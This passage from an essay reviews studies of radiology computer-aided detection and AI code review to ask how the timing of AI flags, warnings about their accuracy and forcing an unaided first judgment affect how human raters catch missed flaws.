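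In the first experiment, students saw the boxes either from the start or only if they asked for them after giving a first answer. Students who had to ask missed more cancers (32% rather than 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% rather than 30%). They asked for the boxes on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. People apparently can't tell when they need help, so showing flags only on request is a poor way to catch flaws that raters don't know they missed.

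In the second experiment, students always answered before seeing the boxes and could then change their answer. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends this arrangement for all clinics. When the paper appeared, US regulators already required radiologists to look at each mammogram unaided first.

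The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. In images with no box, the timing made no significant difference, which is less encouraging for the problem of missed flaws. Students also reported only whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so anyone who believed a misplaced box was credited with finding the cancer even though it was elsewhere in the image.

Students spent about 1.25 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second, so they probably did not search again. But they were no more likely to believe misplaced boxes on images without cancer, which is evidence against this explanation. A test with raters should record which flaw each person reported, so that accepting a false flag on a flawed answer doesn't count as a success.

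But students missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers when the boxes came later, compared with 6% when the boxes came first. They may have been reluctant to change their first answer, like the teachers who seldom revised their scores after seeing an AI's.

People may also search less carefully if they know help is coming. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested this with non-experts. According to Kunar, the participants' eye movements covered less of the image when marks would follow than when there was no computer help.

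The students who judged knee X-rays don't seem to have had this problem. They always answered before they saw the AI's verdict, and these first answers were as accurate as those in the session without AI (both 60.4% by the original labels). They also had to list what they saw in the X-ray before answering, which may have kept them attentive.

Requiring a judgment before showing AI advice is a form of cognitive forcing. Baltay and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. But it doesn't prevent over-reliance. On the 27 clear knee X-rays, seeing the AI's verdict led students to correct 61 wrong answers but also to abandon 40 right ones. Every student answered before seeing the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether answering first reduced over-reliance.

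Raters may not like waiting for the AI's critique. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that showed an AI review immediately and another that gave help on request. They generally preferred the immediate review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them find more bugs.

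Tufano and colleagues recommend using AI reviews after a manual review as a further check, though they accept that this won't save time. An unaided first pass may add only a minute for a short answer, but could take most of an hour for a long code review. A team could compromise by requiring this first pass only for high-stakes outputs and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show what raters find without help, and so whether the flags make them overlook anything.

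### Does it help to tell raters that the AI misses things?

A warning takes almost no effort to add, but a mild one may have no effect. Kunar and Watson told one group that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and warned another that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss one. The two groups missed about as many cancers and raised about as many false alarms.

The researchers then tried a much stronger warning, telling one group that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. They told the comparison group that the boxes were accurate and should be used. When half of the images contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warning still reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. The warning did not significantly reduce the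 number of cancers missed on images without a box in either case.

People kept using the boxes even after being told to ignore them. They found correctly marked cancers about as often as the comparison group did, so the warning did not cancel out the benefit of correct boxes.

These warnings were mainly about wrong marks, not missing ones. In the 2017 and 2022 mammogram experiments, the researchers did tell everyone that some cancers would have no box. People still missed many of those cancers, but we can't tell whether the information helped because there was no uninformed group for comparison.

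Telling people more about an AI's performance can even make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found this by varying how accurate the aid was and whether people knew its accuracy.

Giving raters a specific task may work better than a general warning, though none of these experiments tested such a task. If a critic often misses omissions, the tool could prompt the rater to name one important point in the source and check whether the summary includes it. For long outputs, it could select an unflagged passage for the rater to check before submitting. Researchers could compare these prompts with the warning "This list may be incomplete" by planting subtle flaws that the critic doesn't flag and counting how many each group of raters finds.
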